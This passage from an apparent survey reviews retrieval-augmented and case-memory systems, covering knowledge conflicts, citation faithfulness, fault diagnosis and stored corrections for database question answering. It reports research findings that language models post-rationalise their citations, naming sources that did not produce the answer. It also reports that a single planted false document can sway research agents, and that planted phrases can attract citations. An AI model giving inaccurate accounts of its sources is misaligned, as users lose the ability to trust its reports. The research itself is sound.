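Claude also switched from its own answer to the false one more often for obscure subjects (95.3%) than for well-known ones (71.7%). A correction may therefore be less likely to work on a famous fact that has recently changed, such as who is pope. More encouragingly, when the prompt included Llama's earlier answer, the model switched more often if that answer was wrong (83.0%) than if it was right (56.6%). The other four models showed no significant difference.

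*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Wikidata, a public knowledge base. Each model received a question with the relevant Wikidata facts in one of three versions: correct, missing a necessary fact, or with a false fact in place of the necessary one. The question stayed the same, so only the supplied facts could account for a change in the answer. Each model was also tested on the questions it answered correctly without any supplied facts. When given the false fact and left free to use its own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered just 8.2% of these questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 12.0%. Llama gave a wrong answer to about 20% of the questions and no definite answer to most of the rest, so it did not always repeat the false fact when it failed to answer correctly.

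The scores rose to 67.0% and 32.2% when the models first wrote notes on what they knew about the supplied facts. Pham and Tran also show why no fixed way of handling conflicts is best everywhere. Let a system's score be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and let $\pi$ be the share of retrieved texts that are right. A system that always handles conflicts in the same way has the score

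$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S(1) + (1-\pi)\, S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score on right texts and $S(0)$ its score on wrong ones. Suppose a system that usually follows its input scores 70 on right texts and −60 on wrong ones, which is typical of what they measured with Qwen. If nine texts in ten are right, its overall score is 57, and if only half are right, it is 5. It makes sense to let a model follow a memory in which an expert has checked every case. The same setting would be reckless for a memory that anyone can edit.

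Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, point out that one can't tell from a correct final answer where it came from. If a retrieved page contains the claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis and the model denies it, the model may have detected the conflict or may have ignored the page. On 2,250 questions with doctored passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly, and three Claude models answered 76% to 79% correctly. These figures are far higher than Pham and Tran's, but they cover all questions, including ones that the models could not answer without a passage. Many of the doctored passages must also have contained something useful, since Gemini scored only 44.7% with no passage.

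Chen and colleagues then had each model write out the passage's answer and its own, find the premise on which they differed, and resolve the conflict. This raised Gemini's score to 78.1% and the Claude models' scores by two to five points. But when the researchers corrupted this written reasoning, only Gemini's answers were highly sensitive to the corruption. Writing out the reasoning apparently helped the Claude models, but it controlled their answers less than it controlled Gemini's.

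Cases may conflict less with the model's weights than documents do. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that contradictions between the input and the weights lowered performance on every type of task except those that needed hardly any knowledge. Copying a relation from a stored query arguably needs hardly any, though nobody seems to have compared cases and documents directly. A case that states a surprising fact in plain words is much more like a document.

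A model that follows its input can also follow one bad entry among many good ones. According to *DRNOISE* (2026), a single plausible document with a false conclusion often led AI research agents to adopt that conclusion on tasks they had previously solved. Some did so even after retrieving decisive evidence against it.

### Whether the cited source produced the answer

A system with a case memory could prompt its language model to cite the cases it used, as many assistants cite their sources. Because the model would generate these citations itself, they could be wrong about where the answer came from.

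Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents. They copied a short phrase from the model's answer into another passage and asked the question again. The model then cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 12% of the time if it was unrelated. They concluded that the model often produces an answer first and then cites whichever passage seems to match, which they call post-rationalisation.

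Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that the original lacked. They measured

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

where the control uses the same passages without the planted phrase. The control matters a great deal when the phrase goes into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. After planting, 79% to 90% of the answers cited such a passage somewhere, which looks damning until one learns that all of them had cited it before.

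Khan and Bhuyan planted four words in relevant passages that the answer had not cited, for which the control rate is zero. The model then cited the altered passage instead in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, were no more faithful in their citations.

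Khan and Bhuyan take this to mean that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. But the result only shows how often a planted phrase can attract a citation, and ordinary passages contain no planted phrases, so the true rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because a model may answer from its weights and cite a passage that happens to agree.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them restored or removed the citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the question and the document mentioned the same name. The values at the point where the model produced its answer were not among the most decisive.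 When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing by a factor of 1.2, they recovered more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. This is one small model on simple questions, but in that model, citing and answering are at least partly separate processes. If a language model reports that it used the case about Jamaica, it's still worth asking again without the case.

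### Finding the fault behind a wrong answer

An operator who wants to repair a wrong answer needs to know which part of the system failed. For a system that writes database queries, the main possibilities are these:

| What went wrong | Sign | Remedy | Would adding a case help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memory has no suitable case | A search of the whole memory for the needed relation finds nothing | Add a case | Yes |
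| The retriever missed a suitable case | The memory contains the relation, but the retrieved cases do not | Improve the retriever, or retrieve more cases | Sometimes, if its wording is closer to the question |
| The model did not follow a suitable case | The relation is in a retrieved case but not in the model's query | Change the instructions or the reuse module, or remove distracting cases | Not reliably |
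| The model followed a wrong case | The error also appears in a retrieved case, and goes away without that case | Correct or delete the case | Not reliably, because the wrong case remains |
| The database lacks the fact or has an old one | The query is correct, but the result is empty or wrong | Update the database | No, unless the case itself contains the answer |

If the needed relation is missing from the retrieved cases, the operator knows only that the retriever didn't find it. To learn whether the memory lacks it, the operator has to search all of it, which is easy with logical forms because the relation's name appears in the text. If the memory does contain a case with the relation, retrieving more cases may include it but may also make the answer worse. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that answers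 were best with a moderate number of passages and got worse with more, although the larger sets were more likely to contain the right one. It also distinguishes an easily overlooked fault, in which the retriever finds the right text but the system leaves it out of the model's input.

Tools for document-based systems already automate such checks. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes one that works through them in a fixed order and gives each wrong answer a single main fault. It blames the model only after ruling out missing content and failed retrieval. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses a rule of thumb: the model is at fault if it received more than half of the passages that contain the answer. With cases, one good example may be enough, so it's better to change the case and see whether the query changes. (TeachMe, a question-answering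 system from 2022, lets the user track down the error in a dialogue.)

If the model ignores a suitable case, it may ignore a second one too. The paper on SERAC, a system that stores corrections alongside a model, reports that an unmodified language model often ignored a correction that the system had retrieved for it.

People can make mistakes when they write cases. Two of the handwritten cases that Das and colleagues print as examples, one about the Mexican peso and one about Siamese cats, have the same entity code. At least one must be wrong, though the error may be only in the printed paper. Other cases are correct at first and go out of date. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which sorts the failures of search agents by stage, lists stale evidence separately from a wrong fact in an otherwise relevant document. An operator would handle the two differently because only the stale entry was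 once correct.

Some errors are unrelated to the cases or the database. For a question about the North Dakota State Bison, the entity linker in CBR-KBQA chose the university's bison symbol instead of its football team. The revise step happened to fix the query by finding a relation that connects the symbol to the university. Otherwise, the operator would have had to correct the linker.

On WebQSP, 79 of the 1,639 test questions needed a relation that appeared in no training case, and CBR-KBQA got all 79 wrong. These are about a sixth of its roughly 490 errors. New cases might also help with some of the others, such as those where the retriever missed a case because its wording was too different from the question's.

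## Fixing a wrong answer by adding a case

When none of the retrieved cases contains the relation a question needs, the obvious fix is to add a case that does. Whether this works depends on both the retriever and the reuse module. Das and colleagues tested it on CBR-KBQA in two experiments, one with a relation they had removed on purpose and one with relations the training set happened to lack.

### One correction, step by step

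Their example is a question about a school's colours, such as "What are Harvard's colours?" (the wording is invented). Freebase stores these under the relation `educational_institution.colors`, which appears in none of the training questions. The network has never produced that relation and cannot copy it from any of the 20 retrieved cases, so it writes a query with another relation, perhaps the one for mascots. If the database lists a mascot for Harvard, the revise step leaves the query unchanged and the user gets a wrong answer.

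An expert who reads the retrieved cases sees that none of them is about colours. The expert then writes a new question, "What are Stanford's colours?", and pairs it with this query:

```
SELECT ?x WHERE { Stanford educational_institution.colors ?x }
```

Das and colleagues call this a simple case because its query has only one relation. To write it, the expert needs the exact name of the relation and Freebase's code for Stanford, but doesn't need to know the colours of either university. The new case then goes into the index.

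When someone asks about Harvard again, the new case should rank near the top, since the two questions differ only in the name and the retriever was trained to give names less weight. The reuse module then copies the relation into a query that starts from Harvard's code, and the database returns the colours. The same case could also help with a harder question, such as one about the colours of the university a certain politician attended. For that question, the module has to take the relation for a person's education from another case and join the two relations.

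### The held-out relation experiment

To test this on more than one question, Das and colleagues removed all 136 WebQSP training questions whose queries contain `people.person.education`, the relation between a person and their schooling. CBR-KBQA then failed on all 86 test questions that need this relation. The researchers added the 136 questions to the case memory, without any training, and ran the test again.

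The comparison model was a transformer, the type of network that underlies nearly all current language models. It answered without cases, so it could learn the relation only through training. One version was fine-tuned for 100 steps on the 136 new questions alone, and the other for 300 steps on a mixture with two old questions for every new one.

| System | Accuracy on other questions (%) | Accuracy on the 86 questions (%) |
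|---|---|---|
| CBR-KBQA without the 136 cases | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| CBR-KBQA with the 136 cases added | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| Transformer before fine-tuning | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| Transformer fine-tuned on new questions only | 1.3 | 76.3 |
| Transformer fine-tuned on new and old questions | 53.1 | 57.6 |

Adding the cases took two seconds and repaired about 61 of the 86 answers. CBR-KBQA then did about as well on these questions as on the others, which suggests that copying a new relation from a case is not much harder for it than using a familiar one. A better comparison would be its score on the same 86 questions after training with the 136 cases included, but Das and colleagues don't report it. They also don't say how many of the remaining 25 or so failures had a suitable case among the 20 retrieved. Since the memory held 136 cases for a single relation, the retriever probably found at least one of them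 for nearly every question.

Fine-tuning on the new questions alone repaired the most answers, about 66, but with only 86 questions, a lead of five could easily be chance. The transformer also lost nearly everything else it could do, because nothing in those 100 steps trained it to keep its old answers. It may have learned to write the education relation for every question, which would score well here because all 86 questions need that relation.

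The mixed training is the more serious alternative to the case memory. If the other questions are the remaining 1,553 in the test set, the transformer gained about 50 correct answers and lost about 100, so it ended up worse than before the repair. This result favours the case memory, but it depends on how Das and colleagues did the fine-tuning. The new questions made up a third of the mixture, compared with about a twentieth of the original training set, and a smaller share might have done less damage. Das and colleagues describe the mixed training as careful, but they report only one mixture and one number of steps.

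CBR-KBQA also began almost ten points ahead of the transformer on the other questions, and it isn't clear why the transformer was so weak. CBR-KBQA's reuse module, when trained without cases, scored 67.2% on the whole test set, nearly eight points higher than the transformer. The module's training set included the 136 questions, but their removal can hardly explain that gap, since CBR-KBQA lost so little without them. The fair comparison is therefore between each system and its own earlier score. On the other questions, CBR-KBQA showed no net change, while the transformer with mixed training lost 6.5 points.

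These results cover one relation in one dataset. The conditions also favored a case memory, because the added cases came from the same collection as the test questions and resembled them in style and complexity. An operator who has just found a mistake won't have 136 such questions available.

### Cases written by people

The second experiment is closer to what an operator would do. It uses the 79 WebQSP test questions that need relations absent from the training set, of which there are 94. For each relation, Das and colleagues first looked for examples in SimpleQuestions, a collection of more than 100,000 questions that each correspond to a single Freebase fact. This gave them 292 cases. Where the collection had nothing suitable, two graduate students in their laboratory read the relation's description and wrote a question and its query by hand, which added 72 cases. The 364 cases average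 3.87 per relation.

CBR-KBQA's accuracy on the 79 questions rose from zero to 32.9%, or 26 correct answers, and its F1 score rose from zero to 36.4. About two thirds of the attempted repairs failed, compared with fewer than a third in the first experiment.

Das and colleagues attribute the lower score to the number of cases, about four per relation instead of 136, which gives the retriever fewer chances to find one worded like the new question. But the experiments also differ in other ways. The added cases have one relation each, while many WebQSP questions need two, so the reuse module has to combine a new case with something else. Since there are more missing relations than questions, some questions must need at least two of them, and the query fails if any of them is missing. The cases also varied in quality. One handwritten case pairs the question "What is the Mexican Peso called?" with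 the relation for a currency's code, but someone asking for the Japanese yen's code would probably phrase the question quite differently. Das and colleagues didn't vary the number of cases while keeping their style constant, so the results don't show how much each difference mattered.

The experiment was easier than real use in one way, because the experimenters could read the missing relations off the correct queries for the test questions. An administrator has only the question and a wrong answer, and must find the right relation among the thousands in Freebase. Das and colleagues say that such cases are easy to write for someone who knows how the database is organised, which is plausible, but most users of a question-answering system don't know this. A user can report that the answer about Harvard's colours is wrong, but someone else would have to turn that report into a case.

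Das and colleagues also didn't compare adding cases with fine-tuning a network on the same 364 cases, and they don't report a score on the other 1,560 test questions after adding the cases.

### What a stronger test would include

A stronger test would start both methods from the same network and hold out many relations in turn, on several datasets. Before counting a result against fine-tuning, the testers would try different mixtures of old and new questions, as well as training methods designed to limit forgetting. They would add one case, then three, then ten, to find out how many a repair takes. The people writing the cases would see only what an operator sees, and someone would time them, because the two seconds in the first experiment cover only the computer's work.

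The testers should also track the result for each question, since the score can stay at 69.4% if new errors offset the repairs. Whenever a repair fails, they should record whether the new case reached the reuse module.

Finally, the test should include mistakes that the model has learned to make. Both experiments dealt with relations that the network had never seen. If it has learned to use the wrong relation for a certain kind of question, the new case has to outweigh that tendency, and the old cases that reinforce it are still in the memory.

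No one seems to have published a repetition of the held-out experiment with a current model. Other groups have tested parts of this list on different tasks.

### Adding a new subject to a voice assistant

In *Controllable Semantic Parsing via Retrieval Augmentation*, Pasupat, Zhang and Guu (2021) tested a similar system at Google called CASPER. It translates commands for a voice assistant into a structured form, so that "call Nicholas and Natasha" becomes an instruction to make a call with two contacts. For each command, CASPER retrieves the five most similar solved examples and passes them and the command to T5-base, a much smaller version of the T5-11B network that Das and colleagues used for comparison.

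The commands cover eleven subjects, such as alarms, music and messaging. Pasupat and colleagues left one subject out of the training data, then added 100 examples of it to the memory. They did this for five subjects and averaged the results. They also trained T5 and CASPER from the outset on both the old data and the same 100 examples.

| System | Use of the 100 examples | New subject (%) | Other subjects (%) |
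|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | None | 5.7 | 82.7 |
| CASPER | Added to the memory only | 43.9 | 83.9 |
| T5 | Included in training | 70.7 | 82.7 |
| CASPER | Included in training and in the memory | 72.7 | 83.7 |

As in the experiments on CBR-KBQA, cases added after training let the system produce labels it had never seen, and it remained as good as the plain network on everything else. But unlike in those experiments, the same 100 examples helped far more in the training set than in the memory, and training on them did not hurt performance on the other subjects.

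That training started from scratch, which takes a lot of computation. Pasupat and colleagues also briefly fine-tuned an already trained T5 to add the subject of alarms. When they used only the new examples, the model eventually forgot the other subjects. Mixing in old examples solved the problem, and the fine-tuned model overtook CASPER on alarms after processing 512 examples, though by then it had used much more computation than CASPER needed. Mixed training therefore evidently doesn't always cause the loss that Das and colleagues measured. Pasupat and colleagues suggest using the memory for urgent changes while a model is being fully retrained, which is a more modest role than replacing fine-tuning.

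### Making the model follow the new case

CASPER's results also depended on how its network had learned to use the retrieved examples. A network that performs well without copying from them is unlikely to learn to copy. Pasupat and colleagues therefore replaced the labels in half of the training data with random numbers that changed from one example to the next. The network couldn't memorise these numbers, so it had to copy them from the retrieved examples. CASPER scored 43.9% on the new subject with this mixture, compared with 39.2% with ordinary training data alone. A version trained only on the numbered labels reached 53.8%, but its accuracy on the other subjects fell to 79.2%. CBR-KBQA's training loss, by contrast, includes a term that discourages the cases from changing the output much.

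Another technique lets the operator decide when the model should follow an example closely. Pasupat and colleagues trained a version of CASPER to do so whenever the tag "PLATINUM" preceded the example. An operator could add the tag when a new command closely resembles one the system is known to get wrong. The tag raised accuracy from 89.3% to 93.0% on commands whose examples all had the right structure, but lowered it from 83.9% to 80.6% on ordinary commands, where some of the retrieved examples are unsuitable.

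When Pasupat and colleagues deliberately paired "call Nicholas and Natasha" with a tagged example about chicken spaghetti, the system produced a search for recipes with Nicholas and Natasha as ingredients. The tag helps when the operator has chosen the right example for the question, but a point fix leaves that choice to the retriever.

Pasupat and colleagues also tested whether cases can override what the network has learned. They merged ten pairs of similar labels before training, then separated them afterwards and replaced the contents of the memory with examples that used the separated labels. T5, which has no memory to update, fell from 83.3% to 69.6%. CASPER fell only from 84.5% to 81.2%, so it mostly followed the new examples over what it had learned in training. But this test replaced the entire memory with thousands of consistent examples, while a point fix adds a few cases and leaves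 the old ones in place.

### Tests with newer language models

In *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on GPT-4o at JPMorgan Chase. The model wrote SQL queries for questions about eleven databases from the BIRD benchmark. A second copy of GPT-4o, which had the correct query, played a human expert and explained each mistake until the first copy got the query right or ran out of attempts. The system then stored the question with its correct query. It later answered questions without the expert's help, using up to three of the most similar stored pairs in its prompt.

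| Questions | Without memory (%) | With corrected pairs in memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions again | 35.1 | 77.4 |
| New questions about the same databases | 34.1 | 47.0 |

The score for repeated questions is lower than the 92.0% that the system had answered correctly with the expert's help. When the system met questions with a stored solution again, it got at least 16% of them wrong. Retrieval is unlikely to be the cause, because a question's embedding matches itself perfectly and the stored pair should have come first in the search. GPT-4o apparently had the right query in its prompt and still wrote a different one. The system therefore failed to reuse solutions even in the easiest case, where the question was identical, and an operator would notice this only by asking the question again after the correction.

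Accuracy rose by about 13 points on new questions, compared with 42 on repeated ones. Many of the new questions probably needed knowledge that no stored pair contained. The most elaborate version of the system, which kept notes on the expert's explanations and planned its own searches, scored 81.7% on repeated questions and 51.3% on new ones. Its accuracy tended to be higher when more of the test questions relied on an expert hint that closely matched one behind a stored question. Cook and colleagues did not compare any version with fine-tuning, and their simulated expert never added a case based on a mistaken belief about the database, as a person might.

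Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, counted damage as well as repairs. Their system, also called MIRA, gives GPT-5 a query that another program has written, along with relevant corrections from earlier queries to the same database, and GPT-5 either keeps the query or rewrites it. The change in accuracy over $M$ queries is

$$\Delta = \frac{N_{\mathrm{fix}} - N_{\mathrm{reg}}}{M}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{fix}}$ is the number of wrong queries that became right and $N_{\mathrm{reg}}$ the number of right queries that became wrong. Of 1,785 queries, 655 were wrong at first. MIRA repaired 261 of these and broke 18 of the 1,130 that had been right, a gain of 13.6 points. An earlier method called MAGIC, which condenses old corrections into written guidelines, repaired almost as many queries (247) but broke 80.

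Much of MIRA's advantage comes from checking whether an old mistake has occurred again before applying its correction, which mainly prevents harmful changes. On a subset of 371 queries, the full system repaired 42 and broke 3. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-5 choose among similar corrections without checking them against the database, it repaired 40 and broke 14. A version that stored each correction whole, instead of dividing it into separate repairs, repaired 29 and broke 10.

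Liu and colleagues did not have GPT-5 review the same queries with an empty memory. It might have detected some of the mistakes without the stored corrections, especially as it could look things up in the database, so those corrections may account for fewer than 261 repairs.

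## What a stored correction can contain

Most of the corrections described so far pair a question with a correct database query, which few users could write. Researchers and companies have therefore tried storing other things, some of which ordinary users can supply and some of which the model writes.

| What the memory stores | Example | Who can write it | How it acts on the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
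| A question with its query | "What are Stanford's colours?" with the query that finds them | Someone who knows the database | The model copies parts of the query |
| A clarification | "Similar to" means "with a similar meaning" | The person who asked, even without knowing the answer | A program attaches it to similar questions |
| A fact | A magnet cannot attract copper | Someone who knows the subject | The model reasons from it |
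| Advice about an output | Get in a car before driving | Anyone who can see the mistake | A second model edits the first one's output |
| A lesson | To select the users in a certain experiment, match this exact string | Usually the model, sometimes with a person's approval | The model reads it as an instruction |
| A past episode | The steps an agent took on an earlier task, marked as a success or a failure | A program that logs the agent's work | The model imitates or avoids those steps |

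### Clarifying what a question meant

Some wrong answers come from misunderstanding the question. When a user asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, what word is similar to "good", it answered "wood", which sounds similar. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, built a memory for such misunderstandings. Their system, also called MemPrompt, has GPT-3 state how it understood the question along with its answer. In this case, it stated that it was giving a homophone. A user who wanted a synonym can spot the mistake in that statement and explain that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning", even without knowing a synonym for "good".

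The memory is a table that lists each misunderstood question beside the user's clarification. When a new question arrives, the system finds the closest entry and attaches its clarification if the similarity exceeds a set threshold; otherwise, GPT-3 receives the question alone. For example, GPT-3 receives "What word is similar to surprised?" with the earlier clarification and answers "amazed". The prompt also includes a few solved examples with clarifications, to show GPT-3 how to follow one. The method assumes that a model misunderstands similar questions in the same way.

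Madaan and colleagues used a program to play the user. When GPT-3 misunderstood, the program gave it a clarification from the test data. They also tried a simpler system that fills the prompt with the most recent clarifications instead of searching for them.

| Task | GPT-3 alone (%) | Growing prompt (%) | MemPrompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about words, such as synonyms and homophones | 37 | 80 | 98 |
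| Unscrambling words | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Ethical judgments, clarified with a category | 48.3 | not tested | 60.0 |
| Ethical judgments, clarified with a sentence | 34.4 | not tested | 45.2 |

For the two word tasks, the scores measure how often GPT-3 understood the question, and when it did, its answer was almost always right. The rise from 37% to 98% is so large partly because the task has only five kinds of question, each in several wordings, which means one clarification can help with many questions.

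The growing prompt did as well as the search on unscrambling. It cost about three times as much to run, because the prompts were longer, and it could hold only 2,048 tokens. Today's models accept far longer prompts, so an operator with a few hundred short clarifications could now do without a retriever, though every question would need a longer prompt.

Searching mattered more for the ethical judgments, in which GPT-3 had to decide whether some conduct was acceptable and say which principle applied. Two situations can involve the same principle but share almost no words. For example, filing a false time sheet and telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party are both lies to someone in authority. Madaan and colleagues trained a separate network to guess which clarification a new situation would need, then searched for the stored clarification closest to the guess. This method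 scored 45.2%, compared with 38.5% for an ordinary embedding search.

They also examined a sample of ethical questions on which GPT-3's stated understanding did not match the reference. In 30% of these, the understanding was correct but worded differently. In half, GPT-3 had focused on an unimportant detail, in some cases because of poor retrieval. Another 18% were plain retrieval failures. In one question, for example, a person was pleased to find that an ex-girlfriend had become less pretty. The system retrieved a clarification about looking at someone's social media and approved, although the question was about judging people by their appearance.

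A clarification can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as who the pope is. When Madaan and colleagues tried MemPrompt on factual questions, they used the correct answers as feedback, which a user could give only if they already knew the answers.

### Facts that override a belief

TeachMe, the system that lets users track down an error through dialogue, stores plain statements of fact. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) built it on T5-11B and describe it in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*. It supports each answer with a short set of premises from which the answer should follow, and checks each premise by asking the model whether it is true.

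In one example, a user asks TeachMe whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe still answers yes, now because a magnet can attract copper. The user marks that premise as false, and TeachMe's third answer is correct. The model had two false beliefs, and the second appeared only after the user corrected the first. TeachMe stores both corrections in its memory. When the user later asks about a copper pan, it retrieves the fact that a magnet cannot attract copper and answers correctly.

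For each question, TeachMe finds up to five facts by matching words and adds them to the model's input. To keep the model from ignoring them, TeachMe also makes it write one argument that starts from each retrieved fact, and one without any such constraint, for every possible answer. The argument with the highest score decides the answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \; \max_{c \,\in\, C \cup \{\varnothing\}} s(P_{a,c})$$

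Here $C$ is the set of retrieved facts, $P_{a,c}$ is the argument for answer $a$ that starts from fact $c$ (or from no supplied fact, when $c = \varnothing$), and $s$ is its score. A question with four possible answers and five retrieved facts requires 24 arguments, because each answer needs one argument per fact and one without a supplied fact. The model therefore has to build arguments from every retrieved correction, though it may still give them low scores.

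Dalvi Mishra and colleagues tested TeachMe on two collections of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and QuaRTz. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, a simulated user added the key fact behind the right answer. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OpenBookQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz. Correcting only these mistakes, which made up a quarter of the training questions (about 30% according to the paper's results section), brought accuracy within about one point of what TeachMe achieved with the key facts for all the training questions.

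The improvement is smaller against a baseline in which the same model answered directly, without writing arguments. That baseline scored 75.2% and 74.1%, so the memory put TeachMe only 1.8 points ahead on each collection. On OpenBookQA, the corrections changed 74 of the 500 test answers from wrong to right, but the net gain was only 22, so they must also have changed about 52 from right to wrong. In a sample of 50, about a quarter of the newly correct answers were right by luck, since they rested on an incoherent argument from an irrelevant fact.

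Retrieval was TeachMe's main weakness. For 27 of the 50 wrong answers that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined, the right fact was in the memory but not among the five that TeachMe retrieved. They tried indexing each fact under the question that had prompted it, as CBR-KBQA does with its cases, but the right fact was then among the top five for only 36.6% of questions, compared with 51.0% when they indexed it under its own words. Presumably this is because a single fact about magnets can matter to questions that look nothing alike, whereas a case is useful for questions of the same form.

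They also ran a small trial with eight colleagues from their own institute. They chose 31 questions that depended on five facts and that TeachMe mostly got wrong. Each person corrected it on five of these, which took 19 minutes on average. TeachMe's accuracy on the other 26 then rose from 38% to 55%. Over all eight sessions, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. In one of the seven, a question about which creature uses gills, TeachMe switched from salmon, the correct answer, to penguins after retrieving a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. The trial shows that people can find and correct a false belief through such a dialogue, but the test questions all depended on the facts the users had just been asked to teach.

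### Advice about an output

A correction can also act after the model has finished. In *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), the main model writes a plan for an everyday goal, such as seeing an alligator at the zoo. One plan allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car to happen in either order. A user pointed out that one should get in a car before driving. A second model, the corrector, turned that remark into a specific edit, which a program applied to the plan. The whole system, FBNet, stores the remark with the faulty plan. If a later plan has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to a stored one, the corrector receives the old remark and uses it to edit the new plan.

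Anyone with common sense can write such advice, and the main model cannot override it, because the corrector applies it after the main model has produced its output. But the corrector has to be trained. Tandon and colleagues paid people to comment on 1,542 plans and correct them, and used 843 of these for training. SERAC also relies on a separately trained model to apply its stored corrections.

Given a person's advice about each plan, the corrector produced exactly the expected edit for 38% of the test plans, compared with 3.5% for a version trained without advice. Tandon and colleagues describe this improvement as up to 30 points. To test old advice on new plans, they rewrote 72 test plans so that the same advice still applied, for example by replacing a bus with a train. FBNet produced the expected edit for 12 of these plans, compared with 5 without advice. This is a gain of almost ten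 points, though the paper's abstract gives it as up to 7. Even when given the right advice directly, the corrector succeeded on only 16 of the 72.

These scores are somewhat too low, because an edit counts as wrong if its wording differs from the reference. The low success rate still shows that general advice leaves the corrector a lot to work out. For example, "Get in a car before driving" does not specify which step to move or where. When Tandon and colleagues gave the corrector irrelevant advice, its score fell to 3%, about the same as with no advice.

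### Queries that analysts approve

Companies that let employees question a database in plain language have adopted something very close to the original case memory. Snowflake, which hosts other companies' data, offers an assistant, Cortex Analyst, that turns questions into SQL. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository*, each entry in the assistant's store of approved examples contains a question, such as "What was the profit from California last month?", and the SQL that answers it. An entry can also record who approved the query and when. When a new question resembles a stored one, Cortex Analyst uses the stored SQL to write the new query.

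To add an entry, an analyst asks a question and inspects the query the assistant writes. If the query is wrong, the analyst edits it and runs it again until the result is right, then saves it. This point fix is easier than writing a query from nothing because the model supplies a first draft, but the analyst still has to recognise a wrong query. Snowflake warns that inaccurate entries can make the assistant less accurate. The assistant's responses record which approved query they used, so an analyst who sees a bad answer knows which entry to check first.

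According to Snowflake's *Verified query suggestions (Preview)* (2025), the assistant has also monitored users' questions since October 2025 and suggested which ones to add. An approved query can affect questions that don't resemble it. In the example from Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries*, an approved query counts last month's active users. The software works out from the SQL how the company defines "active" and suggests adding that definition to its general description of the data, where it would apply to every question about active users, even if the definition were mistaken.

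Approved pairs can also serve as training data for a small helper model. Programs that write SQL often fail because they choose the wrong tables, and the average query in BEAVER, a benchmark of company databases, needs 4.4 tables. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) describes a small model, trained separately for each customer, that predicts whether a question needs a given table. A few dozen to about ninety approved pairs were enough for large gains over ordinary search. The main language model doesn't change, but a new pair takes effect only when someone retrains the helper.

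*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant for OpenAI's own employees that stores looser notes. It runs on GPT-5.2 and searches some 70,000 datasets. When a user corrects it, or when it finds something useful during a conversation, it offers to save a note, which the user can accept or decline. A note can apply to everyone or only to that user, and users can also write and edit notes themselves. In one case, a note solved a problem where the assistant did not know how to pick out the data for a particular experiment. Doing so required matching an exact string that was defined elsewhere in the company's software and could not be guessed from the database.

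The only evidence Xu and colleagues offer is one comparison of speed. Without its memory, the assistant was still working on a question about daily users after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With the memory, it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds, because the memory specified which tables to use. They don't report how much the notes improve accuracy. OpenAI has hand-written correct queries for important questions, but it uses them to test the assistant. The tests run continuously, so they can reveal when a change has made previously correct answers wrong.

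### Lessons and episodes that models record themselves

A solved question shows what to do in one case, while a lesson states a rule that should apply more widely. Cook and colleagues compared the two in experiments with a simulated database expert. After each correction, GPT-4o could write down a general lesson from the expert, and the system stored this note with the question and its query. In a version that wrote each query in one step, adding notes to the question-query pairs lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on new questions and 12.9 points on repeated ones. In a version that could plan its work and choose its own searches, adding notes raised accuracy slightly, from 49.4% to 50.8% on new questions and from 76.9% to 79.1% on repeated ones. The pairs alone were better at preventing SQL syntax errors, while the notes were better at preventing mistakes in joining tables.

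Several recent agent systems learn from their own records instead of from an expert. The closest to a case memory is *Memento* (2025), in which an agent stores its past attempts at tasks, labelled as successes or failures, in a growing "case bank". One part of the agent plans and another carries out the plan with tools. The underlying language model is not trained, though one version of Memento trains the retriever as cases come in. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) describes the simplest version of this kind of memory, in which each case consists of a problem, the solution the model tried and a score for whether it worked. For a new problem, the nearest cases are added to the prompt.

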